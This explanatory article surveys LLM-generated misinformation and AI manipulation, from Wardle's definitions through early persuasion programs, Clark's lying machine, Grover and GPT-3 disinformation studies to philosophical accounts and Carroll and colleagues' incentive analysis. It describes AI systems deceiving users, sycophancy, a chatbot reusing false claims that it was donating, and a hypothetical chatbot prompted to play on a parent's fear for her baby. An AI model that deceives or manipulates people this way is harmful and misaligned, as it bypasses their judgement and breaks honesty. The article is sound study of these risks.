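# LLM-generated misinformation as a form of AI manipulation

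## What misinformation, persuasion and manipulation mean here

LLM-generated misinformation is false or misleading text produced by a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs can write fluently about almost anything, including events that never happened. The falsehood may be a mistake, or it may be what a user asked for, such as a fake news story with fifty fake comments to go under it. Because people hold conversations with these programs, an LLM can also generate arguments for a false claim, replies to objections and new lines of argument.

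AI manipulation is related to LLM-generated misinformation but distinct from it. It occurs when AI systems, or people using them, change what others believe or do by bypassing their judgement instead of informing it. Researchers often discuss the two together, and a fake news story may well be both. But a model can spread a falsehood without manipulating anyone, and it can manipulate people using only true statements. The terms needed to explain this distinction come from media research and work on AI.

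### False content and the intent behind it

The usual starting point is *Information Disorder* (2017), which Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan wrote for the Council of Europe. They wanted to replace the phrase "fake news", which politicians had begun using against coverage they disliked, so they sorted messages by whether the content is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. In their scheme, misinformation is false information that someone shares without meaning harm. Disinformation is false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm. Malinformation is genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, often by making private material public.

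Suppose a man who sells water filters makes up a false claim that a town's tap water is unsafe to drink, in order to ruin the water company's name. He is spreading disinformation. His neighbour believes him and forwards his message unchanged to her sister, so she is spreading misinformation. If somebody else publishes the home address of the company's chief engineer, hoping that angry residents will turn up there, that is malinformation, because the address is correct.

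In this scheme, misinformation and disinformation differ only in the intent of the person sharing them, so a message can change category each time someone new passes it on. First Draft, the organisation that Wardle directed, describes the common route in *Information disorder*: someone shares disinformation without realising that it is false, believing that they are helping. The difference matters in practice because telling the neighbour the truth will probably stop her, but it won't stop the filter seller.

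Not everyone defines misinformation by intent, though. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023) asked 150 academic experts to choose a definition, and 43% picked "false and misleading information", while 30% picked the same words with "spread unintentionally" added. Qualitative researchers favoured the second definition more than quantitative researchers did. In *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence*, Kruger, Saletta and colleagues (2024) found that 42 experts broadly agreed with definitions close to Wardle and Derakhshan's, but agreed more strongly on disinformation than on misinformation. They suspect that people increasingly use misinformation as an umbrella term that neither implies intent nor rules it out.

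The umbrella sense is the practical one for text from a language model. Nobody has settled whether a program can intend anything, so a definition that depends on intent would leave it unclear what to call a chatbot's false sentence. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information "regardless of intent", and the word has that sense from here on. Disinformation is the part of it that someone makes or spreads in order to mislead. This definition of disinformation doesn't require an intent to harm, since the filter seller might bear the company no ill will and only want the sales.

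Some philosophers have tried to define even disinformation without requiring intent. A literature review from the Social Science Research Council describes two attempts. Brian Skyrms defined it by harm to the recipient and benefit to the sender. Don Fallis objected that a false compliment may benefit its recipient, and he instead defined disinformation by its function, which can come from evolution or a designer. Fallis's definition might apply to a model whose training has favoured misleading text, whether or not the model has intentions.

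### Persuasion and manipulation

Those terms all describe content and the people behind it, while persuasion and manipulation describe how a message influences the person who receives it.

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication, though some authors reserve the word for influence by reasons alone. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive models, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) both use the broad sense. They distinguish persuasion from coercion because a person can, at least in principle, resist being persuaded. Both divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that the target can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses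 or undermines the target's reasoning, for example by playing on fear.

Definitions differ on what else manipulation requires, above all on whether it has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, is typically cautious, saying only that manipulation "often operates covertly".

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. It builds a reply by adding one word or piece of a word at a time, recomputing from the lengthened text after each addition.

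Developers make such a program in stages. In pre-training, they feed text from across the internet through a neural network, which consists of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. When the network predicts the next word badly, the training procedure adjusts those strengths so that it will predict a little better next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, says this process involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. The resulting program continues text much as people would, but it can predict the next word well without checking whether the sentence is true.

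A prompt is the text a user types in. Most chatbots also work from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the chatbot's operator puts before every conversation and that users normally can't see. The water company's system prompt might tell a model to be polite, stick to questions about bills and supply, and refer emergencies to a phone number. Somebody else could write one telling the same model to convince every visitor that the tap water is unsafe. If the model complied, the two chatbots could look the same on screen.

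Unlike prompting, further training, which developers call post-training, changes the model itself by adjusting its connection strengths again. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on selected examples of what they want, such as helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's answers and adjust the connections so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scores often come from people's judgements of which answer is better. Post-training turns a program that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

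The same methods can make a model more persuasive, because a developer can also score each answer by whether it changed the reader's mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which such training increased the effect on readers. Jones and Bergen list three possible causes of persuasive or deceptive output, none of which assumes that the model wants anything: examples in the pre-training data, rewards during fine-tuning, and instructions in the prompt.

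### A tool for misleading others, or a source that misleads its user

A model can leave people with false beliefs in two situations that are easily confused. In the first, a person uses the model to mislead someone else. For example, a filter seller has a model write his misleading articles, and his readers may never learn that a model was involved. In the second, the model misleads its own user without being asked to, such as when a resident asks a chatbot an honest question and comes away believing something false.

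Research on misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, began by studying AI as a tool for producing scam emails, propaganda and fake news on request. Among the papers Wei and colleagues surveyed, work on the misuse of language models grew rapidly after 2023. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, began by studying the model itself as a source of harm. An early paper, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021), examines what happens when designers build a system that differs from the one they intended, and singles out deception and manipulation as particular concerns. As an example of such a failure, Jones and Bergen describe a system that learns to produce plausible statements instead of true ones.

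The two concerns now often appear together. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests short warnings for people about to talk politics with a chatbot. The general warning is that models "sometimes make honest mistakes" and that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate. A more specific version adds which way the model has been instructed to steer the user. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have shifted their attention from the mass broadcasting of misleading content to subtler problems such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user even when this makes it less accurate.

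Sycophancy also shows that the line between tool and source is sometimes blurred. A company that tunes a companion chatbot for long conversations hasn't asked it for falsehoods, but it has influenced how the chatbot behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products built to hold users' attention reinforced harmful beliefs.

### One false claim in four forms

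The tap-water claim could reach a resident through a language model in at least four ways, and they come out differently.

It could be a mistake. She asks a chatbot whether the water is safe, and the model replies that the town issued a boil-water notice on Tuesday. There was no notice. Researchers call this a hallucination: false content that a model produces without anyone asking for falsehood. The reply is misinformation, and it could do real damage if she repeats it to the whole street. It is hard to find any manipulation in it, however. Nobody was trying to move her, and the reply put no pressure on her judgement. It was just wrong. (Authors disagree about whether to call it deception, largely because they disagree about whether deception needs intent.)

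Or the filter seller could ask a model for a news story about contamination, with a toxicologist who doesn't exist and figures that no laboratory produced, and post it on a site that looks like a local paper. This is disinformation, with the model as the tool. It is also manipulation on El-Sayed and colleagues' account, which covers misrepresenting information in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making. The seller has falsified the evidence that a careful reader would use to make up her mind. If that reader forwards the article in good faith, she spreads misinformation and unknowingly helps his scheme, but she is not herself manipulating anyone.

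He then puts a chatbot on his shop's website, with a system prompt telling it to convince visitors that the water is unsafe. A resident objects that the company publishes its test results. The chatbot falsely claims that the company hides the bad ones, then asks whether she has children. She mentions a baby, and every message it sends after that is about babies. El-Sayed and colleagues see a new kind of risk in exchanges like this, because the system can adapt to each reply and, over a long conversation, shift someone's views in steps too small to notice.

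Misinformation and manipulation occur together in that conversation, but they are distinct. Suppose a sincerely worried resident had set up the chatbot instead, after misreading an old test report. The chatbot gives her reasons, links to the report and suggests that visitors read it themselves. Its conclusion is still false, so the conversation still contains misinformation, but the persuasion is rational. Good reasoning from incomplete knowledge can also cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded by sound argument to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

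Finally, the seller could avoid false statements altogether. He has a model write this text message and sends it to parents late in the evening: "Lead can harm a child's brain before any symptom shows. The water main in your street dates from 1931. Inspectors found lead in the town's water last year. Your children drank that water today." Every sentence is true, but the message leaves out that the inspectors found only a trace, far below the legal limit.

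Genuine content in a misleading new frame would pass a line-by-line fact-check. That is part of its appeal to people who spread disinformation, who have learned, as First Draft observed, that automated systems are less likely to catch it. Wardle herself came to think that the three-part scheme handles such material badly. *Misunderstanding Misinformation* (Wardle, 2023) calls the scheme "overly simple" and describes a fictional opponent of vaccines, Lynda, who shares accurate snippets from official sources without context to support a false story. Lynda has done her research and sincerely means to warn people, so she fits neither the careless sharer nor the malicious one.

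The message about lead is misinformation in the wide sense, because it misleads. But the seller could correct this and keep most of his influence over the reader by stating plainly that the amount of lead was far below the legal limit and that the inspectors passed the water as safe. A parent who reads this need not believe anything false. If fear for her children still sends her to his shop against her better judgement, he has manipulated her without misinformation. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that a manipulator can exploit someone's emotions without giving them a false belief.

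Showing that this happened would be harder, because some fear of lead is reasonable and every advocate chooses which facts to put first. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

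## Earlier research on machines that persuade and deceive

Computers were choosing which facts to show each person long before language models existed. Each early program handled a narrow task, such as writing letters to smokers or arguing about tuition fees. Work on these programs produced many of the methods that researchers now use on language models, and some early warnings about what such methods can do.

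### Computers designed to change habits

In the 1990s the Stanford psychologist B. J. Fogg coined the word captology, from "computers as persuasive technologies", for the study of computer products designed to change what people think or do. Fogg limited persuasion to attempts that use neither coercion nor deception, and he counted only the effects that a product's designers intended. His subject therefore excluded machines that mislead people or sway them by accident, which are the focus of much of the present concern.

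Two other Stanford researchers, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, had found that people treat computers socially even when they know they aren't dealing with a person. In one experiment, people used a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when that computer asked for them than when a different one did, much as they might with a person. This work became known as "computers are social actors", and it is one reason to expect that a chatbot's friendliness will influence even people who know it isn't a friend.

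Captology also raised the question of whether a message works better when a computer tailors it to the reader. A team in Aberdeen tested this with STOP, a program that wrote letters encouraging smokers to quit. As Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001) explain in *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*, each smoker filled in a questionnaire, and the program used the answers to place them in one of seven categories, based on whether they meant to quit and how their reasons for and against smoking balanced out. Smokers who disliked smoking but doubted they could stop got a letter about confidence. Those with no wish to stop got a letter that accepted this and, if they were worried about their health, described the benefits of stopping. The program then filled in the details using rules written by experts.

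The researchers randomly assigned 2,553 smokers to receive a tailored letter, a standard letter or only a note of thanks. The standard letter was what the program produced from a blank questionnaire. Six months later, with saliva tests to check people's claims, 3.5% of the tailored group had stopped smoking, against 4.4% of the standard group and 2.6% of those who got no advice. The tailored letter did no better than the standard letter, though the trial could have missed a small benefit because the team had planned it to detect a rise from 8% to 13% and so few people quit.

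People were more likely to remember and keep the tailored letters. Of those who answered the follow-up, 64% said they remembered getting one, compared with 46% for the standard letter. About a fifth of those who got no advice letter also said they remembered one. A message can be more noticeable without being any better at changing what people do, which is a good reason not to judge a chatbot's persuasiveness by how much people like its messages.

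*Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, by Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, describes the STOP trial as perhaps the most rigorous test of its kind run on a text-generating program up to then. Their later paper, *Lessons from a failure*, observes that AI papers, unlike medical papers, rarely report negative results. Current experiments also compare personalised messages, now written by language models, with a generic control message.

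### How a program chose its next argument

STOP sent one letter and could not respond to the reader's objections. Anthony Hunter, a computer scientist at University College London, worked with colleagues on programs that could, in a field they called computational persuasion. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes one that argued with British people about university tuition fees of £9,000 a year, always taking the side that the user opposed.

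The program worked from an argument graph, a pair $(A, R)$ where $A$ is a set of arguments and $R$ contains every pair $(a, b)$ such that $a$ attacks $b$. Suppose the program's goal is to defend the fees. The objection that students end up in debt attacks that goal, and the reply that a degree is an investment in the student's future attacks the objection. The researchers wrote 146 arguments by hand, drawing on newspapers and online forums. Users ticked their objections on a menu instead of typing them, and the program picked which replies to show.

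To choose arguments well, the system had to estimate what each user believed and cared about. The researchers had already asked groups of 80 people how strongly they believed each argument, and another 110 people to rank concerns such as fairness, education and government finances. They used those rankings, a short personality test and details such as age to predict which concerns a new user would rank highest.

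The program then looked ahead. There were far too many possible conversations to check them all, so it sampled them with Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go-playing program AlphaGo also used. Starting from the current point in the conversation, it tried a reply, simulated the user's answer and continued until the simulated conversation ended. It scored the result on how well its arguments had matched the user's concerns and how strongly the user would probably believe the conclusion. It then credited that score to the moves that had led to it, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

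A rule called UCB1 decided which moves to explore. In its standard form, the rule selects the move $j$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the move's average score so far, $n_j$ is how often the program has tried it, and $n$ is the number of tries for all the moves together. The average favours moves that have worked, while the square root favours moves that the program has hardly tried. After the simulations, the program made the move with the best score, waited for the real user's answer and started again.

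In an experiment with 245 people, this program did better than a version that chose its replies at random. It also answered every objection in 83% of its conversations, compared with 65% for the random version, so some of its advantage may have come from leaving fewer objections unanswered rather than from its information about the user.

This resembles rational persuasion in that users could read each argument and reject it, but the score took no account of whether the argument was true. Hadoux and colleagues deliberately set aside the formal rules for deciding which argument ought to win, because they wanted to predict what people would accept. A developer who trains a language model on whether its answers changed readers' minds also leaves truth out of the score.

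### Donation requests and public debates

Another way to get persuasive arguments is to record people making them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired online workers and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The resulting dataset, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 conversations, and 54% of the people asked to donate did so.

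The researchers labelled the sentences in 300 of the conversations with ten persuasion strategies, including appeals to emotion, logic and the charity's credibility. Only explaining how to donate was clearly associated with more donations overall. The researchers note that the causation may be reversed, since people who already want to give are more likely to ask how. Of 236 people who agreed to donate during the conversation, 88 then gave nothing.

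In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this material to build a chatbot called Jessie. Jessie chose its next argument much more simply than Hunter's program did. It classified the user's last message, for example as a question about the charity or an agreement to donate, and looked up the appropriate kind of response. If the user hadn't agreed yet, it went through its appeals in a fixed order: credibility, emotion, logic, a claim that Jessie was donating too, a request for even a tiny amount, and a personal story. It found its wording by searching the human conversations for replies made in similar circumstances.

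A line such as "I will donate $2 myself" can be sincere when a person types it, but it is false when a chatbot reuses it. Jessie made such false claims without being trained to lie, because it copied what had worked for people.

Of the 790 people who talked to Jessie, 45% donated. The researchers labelled the chatbot either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". Based on research on computers as social actors, they expected the label to make no difference. About a third of each group thought they were talking to a person, and those people were more likely to donate. People who saw only "Jessie" and suspected a bot were the least generous. The researchers took these results as evidence against their prediction, but they had randomized only the label, not what people believed. A conversation that went well for other reasons might have both made Jessie seem human and led to a donation.

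IBM's Project Debater had the harder task of debating an expert aloud on a subject it had not prepared for. In San Francisco in 2019 it faced Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, on whether to subsidise preschool. Each side had a four-minute opening, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute summary, according to ZME Science.

Project Debater split the work among separate components. One searched an archive of newspaper articles for claims and evidence supporting its side of the debate. Another held general arguments that fit many debates, such as the case against banning things people will do anyway. For rebuttals, the system listed points its opponent might make, checked a transcript of the opponent's speech for them and replied to those it found. A final component removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and arranged them into a speech.

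Natarajan won the audience vote. In 2021, Noam Slonim, who worked on the project at IBM, told Scientific American that across about 80 topics the system was still "somewhat inferior on average" to expert debaters (*AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*). A general language model now does the work of all these components from a single prompt, and in controlled experiments such models have since out-argued paid human persuaders.

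### Programs built to mislead

In 2000 the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi predicted, in a paper called *Artificial Liars*, that computers would come to deceive people and one another. He argued that software that negotiates or gives advice will sometimes have goals that conflict with those of the people it deals with, and that a program that can reason about what others believe can also find ways to use their false beliefs.

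Micah Clark's "lying machine", completed in 2010, put a version of this into practice. An earlier paper on the approach, *Persuasion technology through mechanical sophistry* (2008), had presented it as persuasive technology that could be used "for weal or woe", though it would not have fit Fogg's definition of the term. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (Clark and Bringsjord, 2024) explains how the machine worked.

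It exploited errors that most people make in the same way. A puzzle about a hand of cards shows one such error: "If there is a king, there is an ace, or if there isn't a king, there is an ace, but only one of those two statements is true." Nearly everyone concludes that there is an ace. But one of the statements must be false, and in logic an if-then statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. Both statements have the same second half, "there is an ace", so whichever one is false, there is no ace.

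According to the psychological theory that Clark used, people reason by picturing the situations in which a statement would be true, and they tend to leave out what would be false. The machine had a formal version of this theory. It kept its own beliefs separate from its beliefs about what the audience believed, and it chose an argument in roughly these steps:

1. It took a conclusion to argue for and worked out whether the conclusion was actually true.
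2. It collected premises that the audience already accepted.
3. It mapped the inferences that people would be likely to draw from those premises, whether or not they were valid.
4. It gave each inference a cost that reflected how hard it is for people, for instance because they have to keep several possibilities in mind.
5. It found the cheapest route from the premises to the conclusion and put that route into words.

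The machine used how hard an argument was to follow as a proxy for its credibility, on the assumption that people believe arguments they find easy to follow. If the easiest argument included a fallacy, the machine still used that argument.

A seller of water filters could use one of the argument patterns it often uses. "At least one of these is true: if your pipes are old, your water is unsafe; if your pipes are lead, your water is unsafe. Your pipes are either old or lead. So your water is unsafe." This sounds valid, but if only the statement about lead is true and the pipes are old copper, every premise holds and the water may still be safe.

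Clark tested the machine on people with short logic problems. Intuition gives the right answer on some of them and misleads on others. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds measures how strongly intuition influences people's answers. This difference was 22 percentage points for people who worked alone and 68 points for people who read the machine's arguments. In another experiment, participants saw the machine's fallacious argument beside a valid one for the correct answer. The difference was still 55 points, and people remained confident throughout. The results show that putting the correct argument next to a fallacy may not be enough to counter it. Nobody had much at stake in these puzzles, though, so it doesn't follow that the machine could have changed anyone's politics.

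Clark and Bringsjord deny that language models are sophists in the same sense as the lying machine, because these models don't represent beliefs and reason from them. But they accept that chatbots produce convincing bad arguments. The MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (Danry et al., 2025) found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did, even though nobody had given the models a theory of human error.

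### False news on demand

The lying machine's prose was clumsy, as its makers admit, but by 2019 language models were fluent enough to write news. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model built to study how a propagandist could use a language model and how to detect the text it generated.

Grover learned from 120 gigabytes of news articles. It treated each article as five fields and modelled how they go together:

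$$p(\text{domain}, \text{date}, \text{authors}, \text{headline}, \text{body})$$

The researchers trained Grover by randomly splitting an article's fields into two groups and having it predict one group after the other, so that it could later fill in whichever fields were missing. If someone entered the web address of a well-known newspaper and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", Grover would write the article in that paper's style. It could then invent an author and improve the headline.

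The researchers asked online workers to rate articles for trustworthiness on a scale up to 3. Propaganda written by people scored 2.19, while Grover's versions, written from the same headlines and other details, scored 2.42. The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the ratings mostly reflect style. They don't measure whether anyone believed the claims.

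Grover was also the best detector of its own writing. After training on 5,000 of its articles, it could tell them from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. The researchers used this result to argue for releasing strong text generators to the public. But the detector only identified whether an article was machine-written, not whether it was true. In 2019 machine authorship was a workable proxy for falsehood, because hardly any honest journalists used such models. Now many honest writers draft with language models, so knowing that a story is machine-written does little to establish whether it is false.

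Sarah Kreps, Miles McCain and Miles Brundage tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, they reported that readers mostly couldn't tell these stories from human-written ones. How credible people found a story depended partly on their party loyalties, and reading one did little to change their views on policy.

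GPT-3, its much larger successor, did better on persuasion. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University tested it on six tasks from a disinformation campaign, such as rewording a message many times or writing posts to divide a particular group. In one experiment, people read five short messages against sanctions on China, which GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected for quality. These readers were about twice as likely to oppose sanctions as people who hadn't read the messages. The researchers concluded that the model worked best with a human editor.

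All these results are out of date as measures of what models can do. Grover had to be trained specially on news, and GPT-3 usually needed examples to copy and a person to discard its failed attempts. A current model can write a false story from a plain instruction, revise it and then defend it in conversation.

### One model for all of it

The Save the Children task shows this change. Jessie needed a hand-built plan, a trained classifier and a store of human sentences. Three years later, *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting* (2023) described a chatbot that held the same kind of conversation using InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In one sample conversation, it answered all of the user's questions. The user stayed engaged but disagreed that the chatbot was persuasive.

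So generality made persuasion programs much easier to build before it made them reliably good. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo had already imagined several kinds of AI system that might change minds in *Persuasion Tools*, a piece for the Center on Long-Term Risk that he labelled speculation. They included chatbots retrained to promote an ideology and "coaches" that would tell a human persuader what to say next. He expected slow progress and thought defences would improve too, but even small gains worried him. He thought a tool that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would have a large effect, and that software could learn from millions of conversations, whereas past propagandists got slow and noisy feedback.

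Beth Barnes, an AI researcher, developed the idea in a forum post the next year. She argued that people are probably hard to sway in a short exchange with a stranger, but that they might spend months with an AI companion or assistant and come to trust it as they would a partner or a knowledgeable friend. She also argued that it is easier to train a model to be persuasive than to explain things correctly, because a developer can reward persuasiveness just by asking people whether they were persuaded, but needs an expert to check whether an explanation is correct.

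Advertisers and governments had long been refining their methods of persuasion. Jones and Bergen note that language models might add little to these methods, or that messages on opposite sides might cancel out. STOP's failure also shows that personalising a message may bring no benefit in a trial, even when the benefit seems obvious.

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, were concerned more with what happens when personal persuasion takes little human effort than with the best possible argument. Political campaigns need volunteers to knock on doors, but a chatbot could have those conversations with millions of people at once. Some commercial chatbots were already designed for long conversations. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, was built to maximise the number of exchanges per session. According to the company's own study, it averaged 23, compared with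 nine in text conversations between people.

Burtell and Woodside also dropped Fogg's requirement that somebody must intend the effect, defining AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was checking the company's LaMDA model for discriminatory language in 2022 and became convinced that it was sentient. Google hadn't built LaMDA to convince him of that, and put him on leave after his supervisor dismissed the idea.

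## What separates manipulation from persuasion

Whether LaMDA manipulated Blake Lemoine depends on the definition of manipulation. He knew that he was talking to a language model, and nobody at Google wanted it to convince him of anything, so the case for manipulation looks weak if manipulation has to be hidden or intended. The case is stronger if interfering with someone's reasoning is enough. Philosophers developed most of the competing definitions with people in mind, and AI researchers have since tried to make them measurable.

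### Influence that people can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The paper counts influence as covert when the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The weakness may be one that nearly everyone has, such as minding a loss more than an equal gain, or one particular to that person, such as the fear that the filter seller's chatbot exploited after a resident mentioned her baby.

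Hiding the influence matters because people can allow for influence they know about. A shopper who knows that a filter company runs the chatbot can discount its advice or ask someone else. The account also separates manipulation from coercion. A mugger leaves his victim only one acceptable option, handing over her purse, but she understands her situation and can still judge what to do. A manipulator interferes with that judgement while leaving her options as they were.

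Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes it depend on how alert the victim is. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine her colleagues' faces when they see the more expensive model. If she realises what he is doing, the influence isn't hidden, so by this account he hasn't manipulated her, even though he would have done the same to a less observant buyer. Klenk adds that the account puts some of the blame on victims who fail to notice. It could also lead governments to educate the public when they should restrain the salesmen.

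A defender can reply that a manipulative practice may fail, but that by definition it counts as manipulation only if it succeeds. Klenk is sympathetic to this distinction but thinks it abandons the original claim, which was about what manipulators do. The distinction is still useful for language models, because testers can read what a model writes before they know whether it changed anyone's mind.

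### Bypassed reason, tricks and pressure

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Hidden influence is one way of bypassing reason, because people can't reason about something they haven't noticed. Some writers use "bypassing" more strictly, to mean influence that skips thinking entirely. The usual example is a subliminal advert that makes people buy a drink, though such adverts probably don't work. This strict definition leaves out guilt trips, nagging and nearly everything else people call manipulation. Loosening it to cover every non-rational influence lets in too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. One could instead count some appeals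 to emotion as rational, but that requires a way to tell which ones are, which the definition was supposed to provide.

Several philosophers now hold that manipulation makes people's reasoning worse rather than bypassing it. Massimo Renzo, for example, argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons by getting them to use it badly. This account fits language models, which influence people largely through argument and conversation. But it leaves open which reasons count, since a person may have selfish reasons for one choice and moral reasons for another.

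Trickery includes more than lying. Noggle argued in 1996 that there are norms for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make people fall short of them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. A mental state that falls short of its norm is faulty. On this view, the filter seller's message about lead could manipulate a parent even after he had corrected any false impression, because her fear is out of proportion to a trace of lead and has drawn her attention away from the inspectors' figures.

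Authors disagree about whose standards decide what is faulty. Noggle's 1996 version uses the manipulator's own. Under this version, someone who sincerely but wrongly believes that tap water is dangerous isn't manipulating people when he terrifies them about it, because he considers their terror appropriate. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept. But the account is awkward to apply to a language model, which may have no opinion about how frightened people should be. Other authors use an objective standard, which avoids that problem but requires somebody to decide how much fear is appropriate.

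Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are hard to explain on the view that manipulation is trickery, because they can work without fooling anyone. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times isn't hiding anything. Accounts based on pressure place manipulation between rational persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion, which involves so much that nobody could reasonably be expected to resist. In an example from the medical ethicists Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes clear that refusing a drug would be upsetting, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms. But plenty of manipulation involves no pressure, so most defenders of these accounts claim only that pressure is one form of it.

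In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle argues that all manipulation, whether by trickery or pressure, works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" would cover both but wouldn't explain what they have in common. A parent who gives in to a child's nagging for a phone can be making such a mistake if they still think buying it is a bad idea. It is less clear whether nagging manipulates a parent who sensibly decides that a quiet house is worth buying the phone.

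### Influence that ignores reasons

Klenk's own account allows manipulation to be completely open. It has two conditions:

1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method.
2. The manipulator disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk calls manipulation careless influence because the manipulator doesn't care whether the words help the other person see why she should go along. The manipulator may still choose every word carefully for its effect.

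One test for manipulation is whether the influencer would have used any method that worked. The meditation app Headspace, for example, sends its users reminders to be mindful. If its designers chose the reminders to help people see a reason to meditate, they aren't manipulating anyone. But if they would have sent anything that got people to open the app, they are manipulating their users, even if the meditation does those users good.

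One objection is that this account covers much of ordinary life, including a lot of selling and raising small children. Klenk accepts that and replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition, so whether a particular case is wrong is a separate question. But this makes the word much less useful as a warning, because a regulator who learned that a chatbot was manipulative in this sense wouldn't yet know whether to do anything about it.

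Klenk's account fits some training methods well. A developer who rewards a model only for changing readers' minds has built in the indifference that Klenk describes, whatever the model itself cares about. In 2021 Klenk suspected that machines might only be able to influence people in this indifferent way, since most couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. There is less reason to suspect this now that a chatbot can explain in detail the case for and against a purchase. But whether the chatbot is manipulating someone depends on why it gives one explanation and leaves out another, which in turn depends on its training and instructions.

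### What the training rewards

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is about systems that manipulate people without having been designed to. It describes four features that a definition of manipulation might include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and discusses how each could be measured.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training or reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Decision nodes represent the system's choices, structure nodes represent relevant facts about the world, and utility nodes represent what training rewards. If a path of arrows leads from a decision through a fact about the world to the reward, the system can gain by controlling that fact as a means to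 its reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive.

Imagine a news app that shows a resident one article a day for two days and earns a point for every minute she reads. Call its choices of article $a_1$ and $a_2$, her state of mind on each day $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the minutes she reads $r_1$ and $r_2$. How long she reads on either day depends on the article and on her state of mind. The first article also affects how she feels the next day, so the diagram contains the path

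$$a_1 \rightarrow s_2 \rightarrow r_2$$

and the app has an instrumental control incentive over $s_2$. Suppose she starts out calm and the app has two articles to choose from on the first day:

| First article | Minutes read on day 1 | Her state on day 2 | Most minutes the app can get on day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council's budget | 5 | Calm | 5 | 10 |
| "What is in your water?" | 4 | Worried | 9 | 13 |

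If the training rewards only the minutes read that day, the app does best with the budget story. If it rewards $r_1 + r_2$, the app does best with the water story, which gets one minute less of reading on the first day but four more on the second. Nobody told the app to worry her. The path alone doesn't determine whether the app raises or lowers her worry. If worry made her read less, the app would gain by keeping her calm.

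A designer could remove this incentive by rewarding only same-day reading, or keep the two-day reward but have the app plan as if its articles had no effect on her mood. The app would then predict five minutes of reading on the second day whatever it showed her, compare 5 + 5 with 4 + 5, and choose the budget article. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hiding the incentive, because it is still there but the system ignores it. They also point out that the industry first became interested in long-term rewards partly to reduce clickbait, yet a system that plans further ahead has more opportunity to change people slowly.

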